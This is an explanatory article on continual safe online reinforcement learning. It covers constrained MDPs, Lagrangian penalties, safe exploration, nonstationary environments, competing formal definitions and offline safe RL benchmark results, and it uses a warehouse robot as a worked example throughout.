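# Continual safe online reinforcement learning: what it means, where its limits lie, and why changing environments make safety harder

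## Background: reinforcement learning, safety constraints and learning while acting

Continual safe online reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning that studies agents that keep learning for as long as they operate in changing environments and must respect safety limits the whole time. *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning Methods for Nonstationary Environments* (Tomashevskiy, 2026) calls the field "continual online safe reinforcement learning" (COSRL) and places it at the intersection of online learning, adaptation to change and safe reinforcement learning. Most of the field's tools come from the theory of reinforcement learning in unchanging environments.

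### Agents, rewards and policies

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called the agent, by trial and error. For example, the agent might control a robot that carries parcels through a warehouse. At each time step, the agent receives the state, a description of its situation that includes the robot's position, its battery level and whether it holds a parcel. The agent then picks an action, such as driving forward or waiting. The environment, meaning everything outside the agent's direct control, returns a new state and a number called the reward, perhaps +1 for a delivered parcel and 0 otherwise. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions, and it gives the probability of each action in each state. An episode is one run from start to end, which for the robot is a working shift. Some problems have no natural end, so the run continues indefinitely.

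The standard mathematical model of reinforcement learning is the Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward function, a distribution over starting states, and the transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a), which give the chance of reaching state s′ after action a in state s. "Markov" means that this chance depends only on the current state and action, not on how the agent reached that state. The state therefore has to include everything that affects the outcome of an action. If a wet floor doubles a robot's braking distance but the state doesn't include whether the floor is wet, the same action in the same state will have different results for no reason the agent can detect.

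The agent looks for the policy with the highest expected total reward, E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less and keeps an endless sum finite. With γ = 0.99, a reward a hundred steps away counts for about 37 per cent as much as an immediate one. The agent does not know the transition probabilities at first, so it has to learn from experience which actions lead to a high total reward.

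### Costs and thresholds

Ray, Achiam and Amodei, in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, give two reasons why subtracting a fixed penalty from the reward for every near miss with a worker works badly as the only safety measure. First, designers can't work out before training which penalty will produce which level of safety. If the penalty is too small, the agent learns unsafe behaviour, and if it is too severe, the agent may learn nothing. Second, even a penalty that eventually leads to safe behaviour doesn't keep the agent within the limit during training.

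The constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) keeps the two matters apart. Alongside the reward rₜ, each step produces a cost cₜ, a number that measures harm or risk, and the designer sets a threshold d, the most cost allowed. The problem becomes:

maximise E[Σ γᵗ rₜ] over all policies, subject to E[Σ γᵗ cₜ] ≤ d.

There can be several costs, each with its own threshold. A policy that meets every constraint is feasible.

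The E in the constraint denotes an expectation, which is an average over many runs. With d = 2 near misses per shift, a policy that causes none in nine shifts and twenty in the tenth is therefore feasible. In *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024) compare seven formulations, the strictest of which requires cost to stay below its threshold at every step with probability 1. They also record whether each method's guarantee applies during training or only after learning has converged. Of the 17 works on online learning that they list under the expected-cost constraint, one guarantees safety during training, compared with seven of the eight under the per-step constraint with a fixed threshold.

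Critics of constrained reinforcement learning point out that someone still has to write the cost function and can get it wrong. Ray and colleagues accept this, but reply that an agent can learn costs from human data just as it can learn rewards, and that a rule such as "do not strike a human" transfers between tasks better than a reward for assembling widgets does.

### The Lagrange multiplier: a penalty that adjusts itself

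The most common way to solve a CMDP turns the constraint back into a fine, but adjusts the fine during training. *Safety Gym* (2019), OpenAI's set of simulated test environments, illustrates this with a self-driving car that earns money per trip and pays a fine for every collision. The designer chooses the acceptable collision rate, and training raises the fine until the car meets it. The fine is the Lagrange multiplier, written λ. The agent maximises reward − λ(cost − d), and after each round λ rises if cost exceeded the limit d and falls, though never below zero, if cost stayed under it.

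Suppose the warehouse robot has two policies. The fast one cuts through the packing area, with 10 parcels and 4 near misses per shift. The slow one goes round the outside, with 6 parcels and 1 near miss. The threshold is 2, and after each shift λ changes by half the difference between cost and threshold. (Discounting is left out to keep the sums simple.)

| Shift | λ | Score of fast policy | Score of slow policy | Policy used | Near misses |
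|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 10 | 6 | fast | 4 |
| 2 | 1 | 8 | 7 | fast | 4 |
| 3 | 2 | 6 | 8 | slow | 1 |
| 4 | 1.5 | 7 | 7.5 | slow | 1 |
| 5 | 1 | 8 | 7 | fast | 4 |

From the third shift on, the robot repeats the pattern slow, slow, fast. Over each cycle it averages exactly 2 near misses and about 7.33 parcels a shift. No mixture of the two policies does better within the threshold, because using the fast one more than a third of the time would exceed it. When λ = 4/3, both policies have the same penalised score, which is also about 7.33. This equality between the best constrained reward and the best penalised score, at the right λ, is called strong duality, and it justifies replacing a constraint with a penalty.

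The table also shows the method's weakness. Every fast shift breaks the limit, and the first two do so before the fine is high enough to matter. *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls this violation-triggered: the penalty stays at zero while average cost is within the threshold, switches on after a violation, and can lag behind the policy when cost estimates arrive late. Even so, when Ray and colleagues ran several algorithms on Safety Gym, they were surprised to find that the Lagrangian ones beat Constrained Policy Optimization, a more elaborate method that computes its penalty afresh at each update.

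Proofs about such methods usually need strict feasibility, also called Slater's condition. *Stepwise Alignment for Constrained Language Model Policy Optimization* (2024), which applies the same mathematics to language models, states the condition in its usual form, that at least one policy satisfies every constraint with a positive margin. The slow policy does, with a margin of 2 − 1 = 1. This margin gives an upper bound on λ. At the optimal λ, no policy can score above 7.33, and the slow policy scores 6 + λ × 1, so λ is at most 1.33. In general, the bound is a difference in reward divided by the margin. For a given difference, it grows as the margin shrinks, and this argument gives no bound when the margin is zero.

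*Provably Efficient Safe Exploration via Primal-Dual Policy Optimization* (2020) calls the condition mild in practice and uses it to bound total regret (the reward lost compared with the best feasible policy) and total constraint violation. Both grow more slowly than the number of episodes, so their averages per episode shrink towards zero. The method still allows a violation in any particular episode, so "safe exploration" in a title can mean only that total violation is bounded, not that every episode is safe.

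### Learning online and offline

In online reinforcement learning, the agent gathers experience by acting, usually with its latest policy, and uses that experience to improve the policy. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) defines the offline setting as one in which the agent learns from a fixed dataset collected by another policy, such as years of logs from human drivers, and acts only after training is over. The agent cannot hurt anyone during offline training because it does not act. The finished policy may still be unsafe, depending on how well the dataset covers the situations the agent will meet.

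Online reinforcement learning can take place in a simulator or in the real world. Most of the successes of reinforcement learning came from simulators, where a crash does no harm. Ray and colleagues expected training to move into the real world, where mistakes made while learning can cause harm, as tasks came to involve people and systems too complex to simulate.

Methods also differ in which data they can learn from. An on-policy method learns about the current policy from data that this policy produced. An off-policy method can learn about one policy from data that another produced. A common off-policy design stores all past experience in a buffer and trains on all of it. Off-policy learning is not the same as offline learning, because most off-policy agents keep collecting data.

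The difference between on-policy and off-policy learning can affect safety. In cliff walking, a standard teaching example, an agent crosses a grid beside a cliff, loses 1 point per step and 100 for a fall, and picks a random action a tenth of the time. Q-learning, an off-policy method, learns the values of the best path, which runs along the edge, so random actions sometimes send the agent over. Sarsa, an on-policy method, accounts for the random actions in its estimates and settles on a longer path away from the edge. Q-learning finds the better policy but collects less reward while learning.

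### Why exploration and safety conflict

The agent takes those random actions because if it always chose the action with the best record so far, it might never discover a better one. It therefore has to explore, which means trying actions that do not currently look best in order to learn about them. Common exploration rules choose actions at random or treat untried actions as promising, and *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) notes that such rules make no attempt to avoid danger. The paper gives the example of learning about tigers, which is safer to do by buying a book about them than by buying a tiger.

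An agent that doesn't know what its actions do can have no safe way to find out, even if the environment never changes. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, call the simplest form of this problem "Heaven or Hell". An agent faces two actions that it has never tried. One leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, but the agent has no information to tell them apart. No algorithm can guarantee a good outcome, because the agent can learn which action is which only by taking one, and that choice is irreversible.

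*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) proves a much more general result about agents that eventually perform as well as possible in every environment a computer could simulate. Such an agent has to keep trying everything, infinitely often. Assuming that no course of action earns near-maximal reward forever, the paper shows that any given event will, with probability 1, either happen or become permanently unreachable. If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent is either destroyed or left with so little power to act that it could not destroy itself if it tried. The usual definition of success misses this outcome because it compares the agent with the best policy *from the agent's current position*, and an agent trapped in a pit is doing as well as any policy could from there.

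The theorem applies to agents that rule out no computable environment in advance, so a designer with good grounds to exclude the fatal environments can avoid its conclusion. An agent therefore learns that an action is dangerous either by trying it or from knowledge obtained some other way, and guarantees of safe learning differ mainly in the source of that knowledge.

Much of the theory assumes that the agent can get from any state to any other, a property called ergodicity, which makes every mistake recoverable. Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, objected that most physical systems would break before they had explored to any reasonable extent. They showed that restricting the agent to policies that are guaranteed safe is computationally intractable in general (NP-hard), and built an efficient method that searches only some of those policies and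 so may miss the best one.

Other methods supply the knowledge in advance. SafeMDP, the algorithm in *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016), starts from a few states and actions known to be safe. It assumes that safety varies smoothly, so it can use measurements in one place to estimate the safety of neighbouring places. It takes a step only if it can infer that the step is safe and will not leave the agent stranded. With high probability, it never breaks the constraint and explores everything it can reach safely. However, it will not discover a better region that can be reached only through a dangerous one.

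An agent can also ask a mentor for help. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) shows that in general an algorithm must either query the mentor constantly or be nearly certain to cause a catastrophe. The outlook is better when the mentor's policy belongs to a class that is learnable in the ordinary setting, where mistakes are not catastrophic, because the rate of queries can then fall towards zero. The 2025 work extends this to agents that must also earn reward, if what they learn in one state carries over to similar ones. Progress may still be very slow. The regret bound grows with time T roughly as T to the power (2n+1)/(2n+2), where n is the number of dimensions of the state space. Ignoring constants, after a million steps the bound on average regret per step has dropped to about 3 per cent of its starting value when n = 1, but only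 to about 53 per cent when n = 10.

### The assumption that nothing changes

Even where mistakes are tolerable, learning about a rare danger takes a lot of experience. If the robot's designers want to be 95 per cent confident that a manoeuvre causes an accident less than once in a thousand times, and have no other knowledge of the risk, they need about 3,000 attempts without an accident, because 0.999 to the power 3,000 is about 0.05. This calculation is valid only if conditions stay the same throughout the attempts.

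An environment is stationary if its transition probabilities, rewards and costs stay the same over time. (The term "stationary policy" has a different meaning, a policy that depends only on the current state.) Tomashevskiy observes that MDPs and CMDPs both assume a stationary environment, as do most existing methods of safe reinforcement learning. In the warehouse, the multiplier's cycle averaged 2 near misses a shift because the fast route caused 4 every time. If seasonal staff had filled the packing area in the fifth shift, the robot would still have gone through it, because λ was still 1 from the quieter shifts.

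## What continual safe online reinforcement learning means

The acronym COSRL comes from a survey that Tomashevskiy published in January 2026. The acronym puts "online" before "safe", but one of the survey's headings reads "continual safe online reinforcement learning", and its title leaves out "online". *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments* (Coursey, Diaz-Gonzalez and colleagues, April 2026) and Tomashevskiy's follow-up, *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning under Nonstationarity via Adaptive Safety Constraints* (May 2026), also leave out "online".

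Much of the research on this subject uses names older than COSRL, so a search for that term alone will miss most of the work. Bou Ammar, Tutunov and Eaton (2015), in *Safe Policy Search for Lifelong Reinforcement Learning with Sublinear Regret*, presented what they called the first safe lifelong learner of its kind. Khetarpal, Riemer and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Continual Reinforcement Learning*, treat "continual", "lifelong" and "non-stationary" reinforcement learning as names for one subject. Much of the theory appears under the name "non-stationary constrained MDPs".

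### What each word excludes

"Continual" excludes what *Position* (Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi, 2026) calls the train-then-fix paradigm, in which engineers train a policy, freeze it, deploy it, and retrain it only when its performance has dropped too far. AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol, worked this way.

The word "continual" does not require the environment to change. *Continual Learning as Computationally Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Marklund et al., 2023) points out that limits on memory and computation can make endless adaptation worthwhile even when nothing changes. For example, a robot that can store a map of only one aisle would keep relearning maps of a warehouse that stayed the same for years. Tomashevskiy and Coursey et al. both add change as a separate condition, so the field covers less than its name suggests.

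In a survey, Tomashevskiy defines safe learning as maximising expected return while satisfying safety constraints during both learning and deployment, which for a continual learner are the same period. By this definition, an agent that violates its constraints for a week after every change is not safe, even if it satisfies them the rest of the time. The survey also covers algorithms that count a new policy as safe if it performs better than the old one, but better performance doesn't guarantee that the constraints are satisfied. For example, a delivery robot could deliver more parcels while also hitting more people.

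"Online" means that the agent learns by interacting with its environment rather than from a fixed dataset. In Tomashevskiy's setting, the agent gets one run through each task before the environment changes, and it cannot return to a task to collect more data.

"Reinforcement learning" excludes problems in which the right answer arrives afterwards whatever the agent did. Kumar and colleagues use the example of a program that predicts electricity prices. The next day's price shows how wrong the prediction was, and would have done so for any prediction. The warehouse robot finds out only about the route it took. (Kumar and colleagues do fit the price predictor into reinforcement learning as a special case, with accuracy as the reward, but a bad guess there teaches as much as a good one.)

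### Two formal definitions

Tomashevskiy describes the agent's life as an endless series of tasks, each an MDP that stays the same until the next changepoint. (The survey calls these stretches "episodes".) The agent does not know in advance how many tasks there will be, how long they will last or in what order they will come. It looks for the policy that solves:

maximise E[Σᵢ Σₜ γᵗ rₜ], summed over all tasks i and over the steps t within each task, subject to

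- f ≤ σ, where the cost function f and its threshold σ never change;
- f_z ≤ σ_z, where the cost function depends on the context z;
- t_adj ≤ σ_adj, where t_adj is the adaptation time and σ_adj the longest that is acceptable.

Tomashevskiy uses a self-driving car to explain why context is needed. A limit of 40 miles per hour that suits the test area may be dangerous on a highway, where other traffic moves faster, and is far too high off-road or in snow. The limit has to change with the conditions, although the goal is always to avoid collisions.

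Coursey and colleagues define a non-stationary constrained MDP, in which every task has its own transition probabilities, rewards, costs and thresholds, while the sets of states and actions stay the same. Write V_κ(π, s) for the expected discounted reward of policy π in task κ, starting from state s, and C_κ(π, s) for its expected discounted cost. During task τ, the agent looks for the policy π that solves:

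maximise V_τ(π, s), subject to

- V_κ(π, s) ≥ V_κ(π*_κ, s) − ε for every past task κ;
- C_κ(π, s) ≤ d_κ for every past task κ and for the current task τ.

Here π*_κ is the best policy the agent found in task κ, and ε is the loss of reward the designer will tolerate. Suppose the warehouse robot learned to deliver 8 parcels a shift in summer, with a threshold of 2 near misses and ε = 1. In December it may adopt only a policy that meets December's threshold and would still deliver at least 7 parcels with at most 2 near misses in summer conditions.

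| | Tomashevskiy | Coursey and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Reward to maximise | Over the agent's whole life | In the current task |
| Costs to limit | Fixed and context-dependent | Those of the current task and all past tasks |
| Forgetting | Left out | Reward on past tasks may fall by at most ε |
| Adaptation time | Has an upper limit | Has no limit |
| Changes | Of any size | Abrupt and large |
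| Changepoints | Unknown in advance | Known to the agent when they happen |
| Constraints | Hard or soft | Soft |

They disagree most about forgetting. Tomashevskiy leaves it to separate research, whereas Coursey and colleagues consider avoiding it a necessary first step. They give the example of a Mars rover, which should not have to relearn how to cross familiar terrain when it returns.

They assume known changepoints so they can test how well an agent learns without also testing how well it detects change. They also simplify the problem by using soft constraints, which have to hold only on average, so they can study how safety trades off against adaptation. Under a hard constraint, even one violation would be unacceptable, so the agent could never be allowed to forget how to avoid one.

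The assumption about changepoints leaves out much of the danger, though. When seasonal staff fill the packing area, nobody tells the robot that a new task has begun. In the May paper, Tomashevskiy argues that the critical risk often arises while the agent is detecting a change, interpreting it and adapting.

Both definitions also have technical gaps. In Tomashevskiy's objective, the discount restarts with each task, so the sum over infinitely many tasks can be infinite. A robot that receives a reward of 6 per task and one that receives 10 would both have an infinite total, so the objective cannot rank them, though the average reward per task could. The May paper avoids this problem by summing reward and cost over a finite horizon.

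Coursey and colleagues constrain the policy that the agent is searching for, but not the policies it uses during the search. They call violations during adaptation unacceptable in their abstract, but their definition doesn't rule them out. The definition also measures forgetting against the agent's own earlier policy, so an agent that learned a task badly has only a low standard to maintain. It is stricter than the usual CMDP in one respect, because the cost limit must hold from every state, not just on average over the starting states. There may be no policy that meets this limit if a robot is already moving at full speed towards a worker.

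### How long adaptation may take

Tomashevskiy introduces adaptation with the condition that, as t goes to infinity, J* − J** must fall to σ or below, where J* is the best possible performance in the new task and J** is the agent's own. This condition does not limit how long adaptation takes. Suppose two robots are both 8 parcels a shift short of the best possible performance after a change, and σ is 1. One halves its shortfall every shift and gets down to 1 after 3 shifts, while the other halves it every 1,000 shifts and takes 3,000. Both meet the condition. But if the environment changes again after 100 shifts, the slower robot will still be about 7.5 parcels short and won't have adapted to the first change.

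The limit therefore has to come from the separate constraint t_adj ≤ σ_adj, whose meaning depends on how t_adj is measured. The survey gives two measures. One is the earliest time at which the shortfall is at most σ. The other, which Tomashevskiy calls naive but uses to define t_adj, is the earliest time at which J* and J** change at the same speed. By that second measure, a robot stuck at 2 parcels when 10 are possible has adapted immediately, because neither number is changing. Measuring the shortfall avoids this mistake but requires knowing the best possible performance in a task the agent has only just encountered. Neither measure includes cost, so a robot could count as recovered while it still causes too many near misses.

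Even a well-measured limit may be impossible to meet. If σ_adj allows 100 attempts, but ruling out a rare accident by trial alone takes about 3,000, the agent needs knowledge of the new task from another source.

In the May paper, Tomashevskiy uses adaptation speed as a warning signal rather than a requirement. The agent forecasts how far the context will move over the next H steps and divides that distance by H to get the adaptation speed it will need. It then divides this by an estimate of how fast it can adapt. If the ratio is above 1, the agent tightens its safety constraints before the change arrives. This works only for changes that the agent can forecast, and the ratio may be close to zero just before an unforeseen change.

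### When an agent counts as still learning

*A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Precup and colleagues, 2023) gives the standard definition, under which a problem is continual if "the best agents never stop learning". The definition relies on a set of behaviours called a basis. For a neural network, the basis could be every possible setting of its weights. A learning rule picks one member of the basis after each new experience. An agent has stopped learning if, from some point on, it always behaves like the same member of the basis.

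Abel and colleagues' main example has ten MDPs that look identical to the agent but have different best policies. The environment has a 0.001 chance of switching MDPs at every step, so each one lasts about a thousand steps on average. Any agent that settles on one policy will have the wrong one after the next switch. They compared two versions of Q-learning, one that always gives new experience the same weight and one that gradually reduces that weight to zero. Over 250 runs, the version that kept learning earned more reward.

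The definition does not include safety constraints. The simplest way to add one is to consider only agents that meet it, and then ask whether the best of those keep learning. Adding the constraint may change the answer. Suppose the fast route is best in quiet months but dangerous in busy ones, and the robot can find out which kind of month it is only by driving that route. If the constraint allows no near misses, the best agent that meets it always takes the slow route. A strict enough constraint can thus turn a continual problem into one that a fixed policy solves.

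Whether an agent counts as a continual learner also depends on the basis. Suppose a robot's weights never change after deployment, but it records its recent braking distances and slows down when they suggest a wet floor. The robot is a continual learner if the basis consists of policies without memory, one for each speed, because it switches between them for as long as it runs. If the basis instead consists of policies with memory, one for each setting of the network's weights, the robot stays on one policy and has learned nothing since deployment.

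Abel and colleagues prove that, under their definition, every continual problem, with one minor exception, stops being continual for some other choice of basis. They argue that any definition involving convergence needs some reference set, and that limits on computing power usually determine the choice in practice. Behdin and colleagues accept that a system with fixed weights and a memory could in principle count as a continual learner, but they leave open whether a finite memory is enough for exploring and for working out which past action led to which reward.

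Neither formal definition of the safe problem requires weights to change, so the robot with the braking record could satisfy both. Its safety depends on the range of conditions it can recognise. It can handle water because its training included wet floors. If the floor is covered in something that makes the wheels slip in an unfamiliar way, the robot's record may show that something is wrong without giving it a way to learn the right response.

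A robot that engineers retrain every night from the day's logs is another borderline case. It learns from stored data, but its own latest policy produced that data, so the process as a whole is online. Behdin and colleagues accept that periodic retraining is a learning rule like any other. They distinguish cases by who decides when and how to update, so retraining is genuinely continual when the agent triggers it and less so when people do. Yet one of their examples of successful continual learning is Cursor Tab, a code-completion system whose makers collect data and roll out a new model every one and a half to two hours, which differs from nightly retraining mainly in the length of the cycle.

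Retraining the robot each night lets engineers test the safety of its new policy before the morning shift, which they could not do if the robot updated itself at every step. But if temporary staff arrive at nine in the morning, the robot cannot learn about them until night. By Tomashevskiy's definition, nightly retraining is acceptable only where σ_adj is at least a day.

Behdin and colleagues discuss the broader objection that a fixed policy is safer because people can test it exhaustively. They reply that a fixed policy gets worse as the world changes or needs human intervention, which has its own risks. This shows that freezing a policy does not keep it safe, but showing that an agent that keeps learning is safer would require comparing particular systems.

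### Which old tasks an agent has to remember

Suppose the warehouse permanently closes its old packing hall. Coursey and colleagues' definition still requires the robot to be able to work there safely and almost as well as before. Each new task adds constraints and removes none, so the set of permitted policies can shrink but never grow.

Kumar and colleagues take the opposite view, that forgetting information which will never be useful again is not "catastrophic". *The Need for a Big World Simulator* (2024) builds this view into its definition of forgetting. At each step, forgetting is the information about the future that was in the agent's previous memory but is in neither its new memory nor its latest observation. If a robot loses everything it knew about the closed hall, the loss does not count as forgetting under this definition.

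The agent usually cannot tell which tasks will come back. Bou Ammar and colleagues assume that any earlier task may return at any time, so their agent has to stay good at all of them. Kumar and colleagues would have the agent maximise its average reward over an endless future, within its computing limits, and remember only what helps it do so. This is reasonable for reward but can go badly wrong for safety, because a task that returns for one shift in ten thousand hardly affects the average. An agent short of memory would forget that task first, even if it was the one with the lethal hazard. A rule about what an agent may forget must therefore consider how much harm could occur in a task as well as how often the task returns.

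Some tasks conflict so directly that no amount of memory helps. In *Same State, Different Task*, Kessler, Parker-Holder and colleagues (2021) call this interference and distinguish it from forgetting. They trained networks on images that each contained two digits. One task was to name the digit at the top left, and the other was to name the digit at the bottom right. With a single output layer, the network lost the first task almost completely when it learned the second, even with established methods for preventing forgetting. Because the images were the same in both tasks, a network with one output and no task label could not have been right in both. Giving each task its own output layer solved the problem.

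Interference can make Coursey and colleagues' constraints impossible to satisfy. Suppose forklifts use the left aisle in the first task and the right aisle in the second. The robot cannot see which task it is in, and it picks one aisle at the start of each shift. The aisle with forklifts causes 4 near misses, the other causes none, and the threshold is 1 in both tasks. If the robot goes left with probability p, the expected number of near misses is 4p in the first task and 4(1 − p) in the second. The first threshold requires p ≤ 1/4 and the second requires p ≥ 3/4, so no policy meets both. Each task on its own has a policy with no near misses, so strict feasibility in every task, which many proofs for CMDPs assume, does not guarantee that the combined problem has a solution.

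Knowing the changepoints does not remove the conflict unless the state includes a label for the task, because the policy in Coursey and colleagues' definition chooses its action from the state alone. Bou Ammar and colleagues avoid the conflict by giving each task its own policy parameters, which the agent builds from shared components. Each task's safety constraints then apply to that task's parameters, so the robot can go right in one task and left in the other.

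The agent still has to work out which task it is in. Kessler and colleagues' method tries the output layers to see which earns the most reward. In the warehouse, trying the wrong layer means the agent drives into the aisle with the forklifts.

### Safety without resets or optimal policies

All the definitions of safety so far compare averages over many runs, and Coursey and colleagues' definition also refers to a best policy for each task. Bowling and Elelimy (2025), in *Rethinking the Foundations for Continual Reinforcement Learning*, argue that continual learning has to give up both. They object to the field's habits of modelling the world as an MDP, aiming for an optimal policy, judging agents by expected total reward, and testing them in environments that restart after each episode. If an optimal fixed policy exists and the agent finds it, there is nothing left to learn. Outside a simulator,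 nobody can reset the world to its starting state, so nobody can estimate an average over many runs from the same start.

Their criticism applies to costs as much as to rewards. "At most 2 near misses per shift on average" has a clear meaning if shifts repeat under the same conditions. If every shift leaves the warehouse a little different, it is unclear what the average is taken over. Coursey and colleagues' condition on forgetting has the same difficulty. In a simulator, they can bring back an old task and measure how well the agent does, but engineers in a working warehouse would have to wait for summer conditions to return.

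Bowling and Elelimy propose to judge an agent only on the situations it reaches. At each moment t, they compare the reward the agent can expect over the next H steps with what it could expect if it changed its policy in a specified way from then on. The average of these differences over time is the regret for that change. An agent is "hindsight rational" if its regret approaches zero for every change in a chosen set, such as switching to any one fixed policy. This criterion requires neither resets nor an optimal policy.

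It has a serious gap as a standard of safety. Suppose the robot falls down a stairwell on its first day and can no longer move. No change of policy would then earn it more reward, so its regret is zero at every later step and its average regret approaches zero. A limit on harm has to count the fall itself, whatever the robot could have done afterwards. The test for asymptotic optimality that Cohen, Catt and Hutter studied has the same gap. Bowling and Elelimy acknowledge a related limit: their measure cannot rank two agents, because each agent's history leads it into different situations.

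Measuring regret can also conflict with safety. To estimate how much reward a different policy would have received, the agent must sometimes take the actions that policy would take. Bowling and Elelimy note that a sufficiently random learning rule makes this possible. A robot that never drives through the packing area collects no data on what would happen if it did, but a robot should not try the most dangerous alternatives just to collect such data.

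A risk measure is a rule that turns uncertain outcomes into a single number. *Ergodic Risk Measures* (Rojas and Lee, 2025) sets two conditions for using one in an agent that learns forever. The agent must be able to compute its risk from a finite stretch of observations, because its memory is finite, and new observations must keep influencing its assessments and behaviour indefinitely. Measuring total risk over a finite period fails the second condition, because nothing that happens afterwards counts, while measuring it over an infinite period fails the first, because the agent would need unlimited memory.

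Rojas and Lee also reject nested risk measures, which build up today's risk step by step from the risk at later times. Such measures are time-consistent, which they take to mean that the agent's ranking of two outcomes by risk can never change. This part of their argument is doubtful because an ordinary expected value, updated as new information arrives, is time-consistent in the standard sense, yet new information can reverse which of two outcomes has the higher expected cost.

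Their case against measuring risk up to a set date is stronger, and it is a reason for a continual agent to assess its safety over a moving window of recent experience. The length of the window then becomes part of the definition of safety. For a manoeuvre that causes an accident once in 1,000 attempts, a window of 500 attempts has about a 60 per cent chance of containing no accidents.

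## How it differs from offline safe RL, safe online RL, continual RL and adaptive control

Several older fields share some but not all of COSRL's requirements. They differ in where the agent's data come from, whether the agent can cause harm while it learns, whether its environment may change, what counts as success, and what its designers must know beforehand.

### Offline safe reinforcement learning

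Offline safe reinforcement learning uses only a fixed log of past behaviour to find a policy that stays within a cost limit. In *Beyond Hard Constraints*, Brahmanage and Kumar (2026) train agents to steer ships through the Singapore Strait, which is too crowded for an agent to learn there by trial and error. The agents learn instead from records of the positions, speeds and headings that ships in the strait already transmit.

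Offline training causes no new harm, since any harm in the log has already happened. The learner needs those unsafe examples, because a log in which every ship keeps well clear of the others doesn't show how close is too close. *Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline* (2026) deals with logs that have no unsafe examples, but its method needs a description of the constraint as well as the data.

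Keswani, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance*, give the usual statement of the problem, which is a CMDP with one extra constraint:

D(π ‖ π_β) ≤ ε.

Here π_β is the policy that produced the log, D measures how far the new policy π departs from it, and ε is the largest departure allowed. An offline agent needs this extra constraint because it cannot check its estimates for actions that are missing from the log.

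Suppose ten untried manoeuvres would each cause 3 near misses, and the agent's estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1. The lowest of the ten estimates will be about 1.5 on average, which looks safe if the threshold is 2. An agent that picks the action with the fewest estimated near misses therefore tends to pick the one it has underestimated most. An online agent would discover the error by trying the manoeuvre, but an offline agent keeps the wrong estimate and also uses it to judge the earlier actions that lead to the manoeuvre, so the error spreads to those estimates too.

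### An offline algorithm step by step

Brahmanage and Kumar's algorithm, BCRL, treats the cost threshold as a budget that the agent spends as it goes. Training has three steps:

1. The algorithm ignores reward. For each logged action a in state s, it estimates Q(s, a), the lowest expected cost from then on if the agent behaves as safely as possible afterwards. V(s) is the lowest Q available in state s. The calculation uses only actions in the log, which avoids guesses about the others.
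2. It attaches a budget δ to each logged step, drawn at random between Q(s, a) and the highest possible cost. Each action therefore appears in the new dataset only with budgets large enough to pay for it.
3. It trains a policy for reward on the new dataset with an ordinary offline method. This policy chooses its actions from the state and the remaining budget together.

When the policy runs, its budget after each step becomes δ′ = V(s′) + (δ − Q(s, a))/γ, where s′ is the new state. Just subtracting the near misses so far would not work when outcomes are random. Suppose the warehouse robot has a budget of 2 near misses and considers a route through the packing area (ignoring discounting). Half the time the area is crowded and at least 3 near misses follow, and half the time it is empty and none need follow. Q is therefore 1.5, which is within the budget. But if the area turns out to be crowded,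 a budget of 2 is too small for any action. The formula raises the budget to 3.5 in the crowded case and cuts it to 0.5 in the empty one, so the average is still 2.

Brahmanage and Kumar prove that a policy that takes only affordable actions meets the threshold in expectation, as long as some policy can meet it and Q and V are exact. Because the guarantee is about an average, the robot in the example may still cause 3.5 near misses on a bad day.

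### Results on the DSRL benchmark

*Datasets and Benchmarks for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2023) introduced DSRL (Datasets for Safe Reinforcement Learning), the standard test for offline safe RL. DSRL has 38 tasks in three simulators, two with simple robots and one with cars. Its data comes from more than 75,000 recorded runs of safe online RL agents trained under a range of limits on safety violations.

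Keswani and colleagues tested eight methods, including their own, FOCAL, on 26 of the tasks. They counted a method as safe on a task if its average cost per episode was within the limit.

| Method | How it works | Tasks within the limit, of 26 |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | Imitates the whole log | 0 |
| BCQ-Lag | Penalises cost with a Lagrange multiplier | 1 |
| COptiDICE | Corrects for differences between the situations in the log and those the new policy would meet | 2 |
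| CDT | Predicts actions from a target reward and a target cost | 10 |
| CPQ | Raises the estimated cost of actions outside the log | 12 |
| LSPC | Imitates logged actions, giving more weight to those with better estimated results | 15 |
| FISOR | Pursues reward only where it estimates that it can avoid all future cost | 26 |
| FOCAL | Makes the same distinction, then discards candidate actions that it estimates to be unsafe | 26 |

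A policy can stay within the cost limit and still earn little reward. On all twelve tasks where CPQ stayed within the limit, it earned about as much reward as the worst run in the log, or less. On a scale where 0 is the worst run's reward and 1 the best run's, FOCAL scored 0.47 and 0.54 on the two sets of robot tasks, while FISOR scored 0.33 and 0.39. On the driving tasks their rewards were almost equal, but FOCAL's cost averaged 70 per cent of the limit and FISOR's 25 per cent.

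A perfect score also doesn't mean that every trained policy was safe, because each result averages three training runs. On CarGoal2, where a simulated car must reach a goal, FOCAL's mean cost was 0.65 of the limit, with a standard deviation of 1.10 between runs. Cost cannot be negative, so one of the three policies must have averaged about 1.9 times the limit.

The choice of cost limit also matters a great deal. Brahmanage and Kumar tested BCRL on all 38 tasks under three limits, and its average cost was within the limit in each simulator. On the tasks from Safety-Gymnasium, one of the robot simulators, CDT's average cost was 1.06 times the limit in their tests and 3.65 times the limit in tests by Keswani and colleagues, who used a single limit and fewer tasks.

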